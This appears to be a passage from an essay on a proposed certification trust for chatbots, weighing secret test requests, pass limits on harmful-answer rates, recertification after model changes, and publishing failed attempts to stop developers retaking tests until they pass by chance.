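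The trust would therefore have to apply the limit to the secret requests separately. This chatbot would have less than a 1% chance of passing that part. But with only 100 secret requests, a good chatbot with a true rate of 2% would fail about one time in seven, so the trust would need more requests or repeated runs. It would also have to replace the secret requests regularly, because developers could record the requests their chatbots receive.

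The evidence for ending a certificate when the model changes is also indirect. TRUSTe's decline concerned who joined, so it doesn't show how fast a certified product goes out of date. The differences between models from the same developer are better evidence, since they are large enough to make an old result misleading. A strict rule could be expensive for a developer that makes small changes every week, so the trust could run a short automated test after small changes and require a full review after new training.

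Publishing failures prevents a developer from retaking the test until it passes by chance. A chatbot that gives harmful answers 4% of the time would pass Plumbline's 3% limit in about 15% of runs. If its developer could take the test five times and report only the best result, the chance of a pass would be about 56%. Developers would have to register each attempt before they saw the score, because otherwise they could withhold the failures.

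None of the studies tested whether publishing failures makes a mark more accurate. Edelman recommended that regulators make certifiers publish complaints, so that outsiders could see whether anyone had investigated them. Publishing failures may deter cautious developers from applying. The trust could reduce that risk by letting developers practise on the public requests first, and by publishing any later pass next to the earlier failure.
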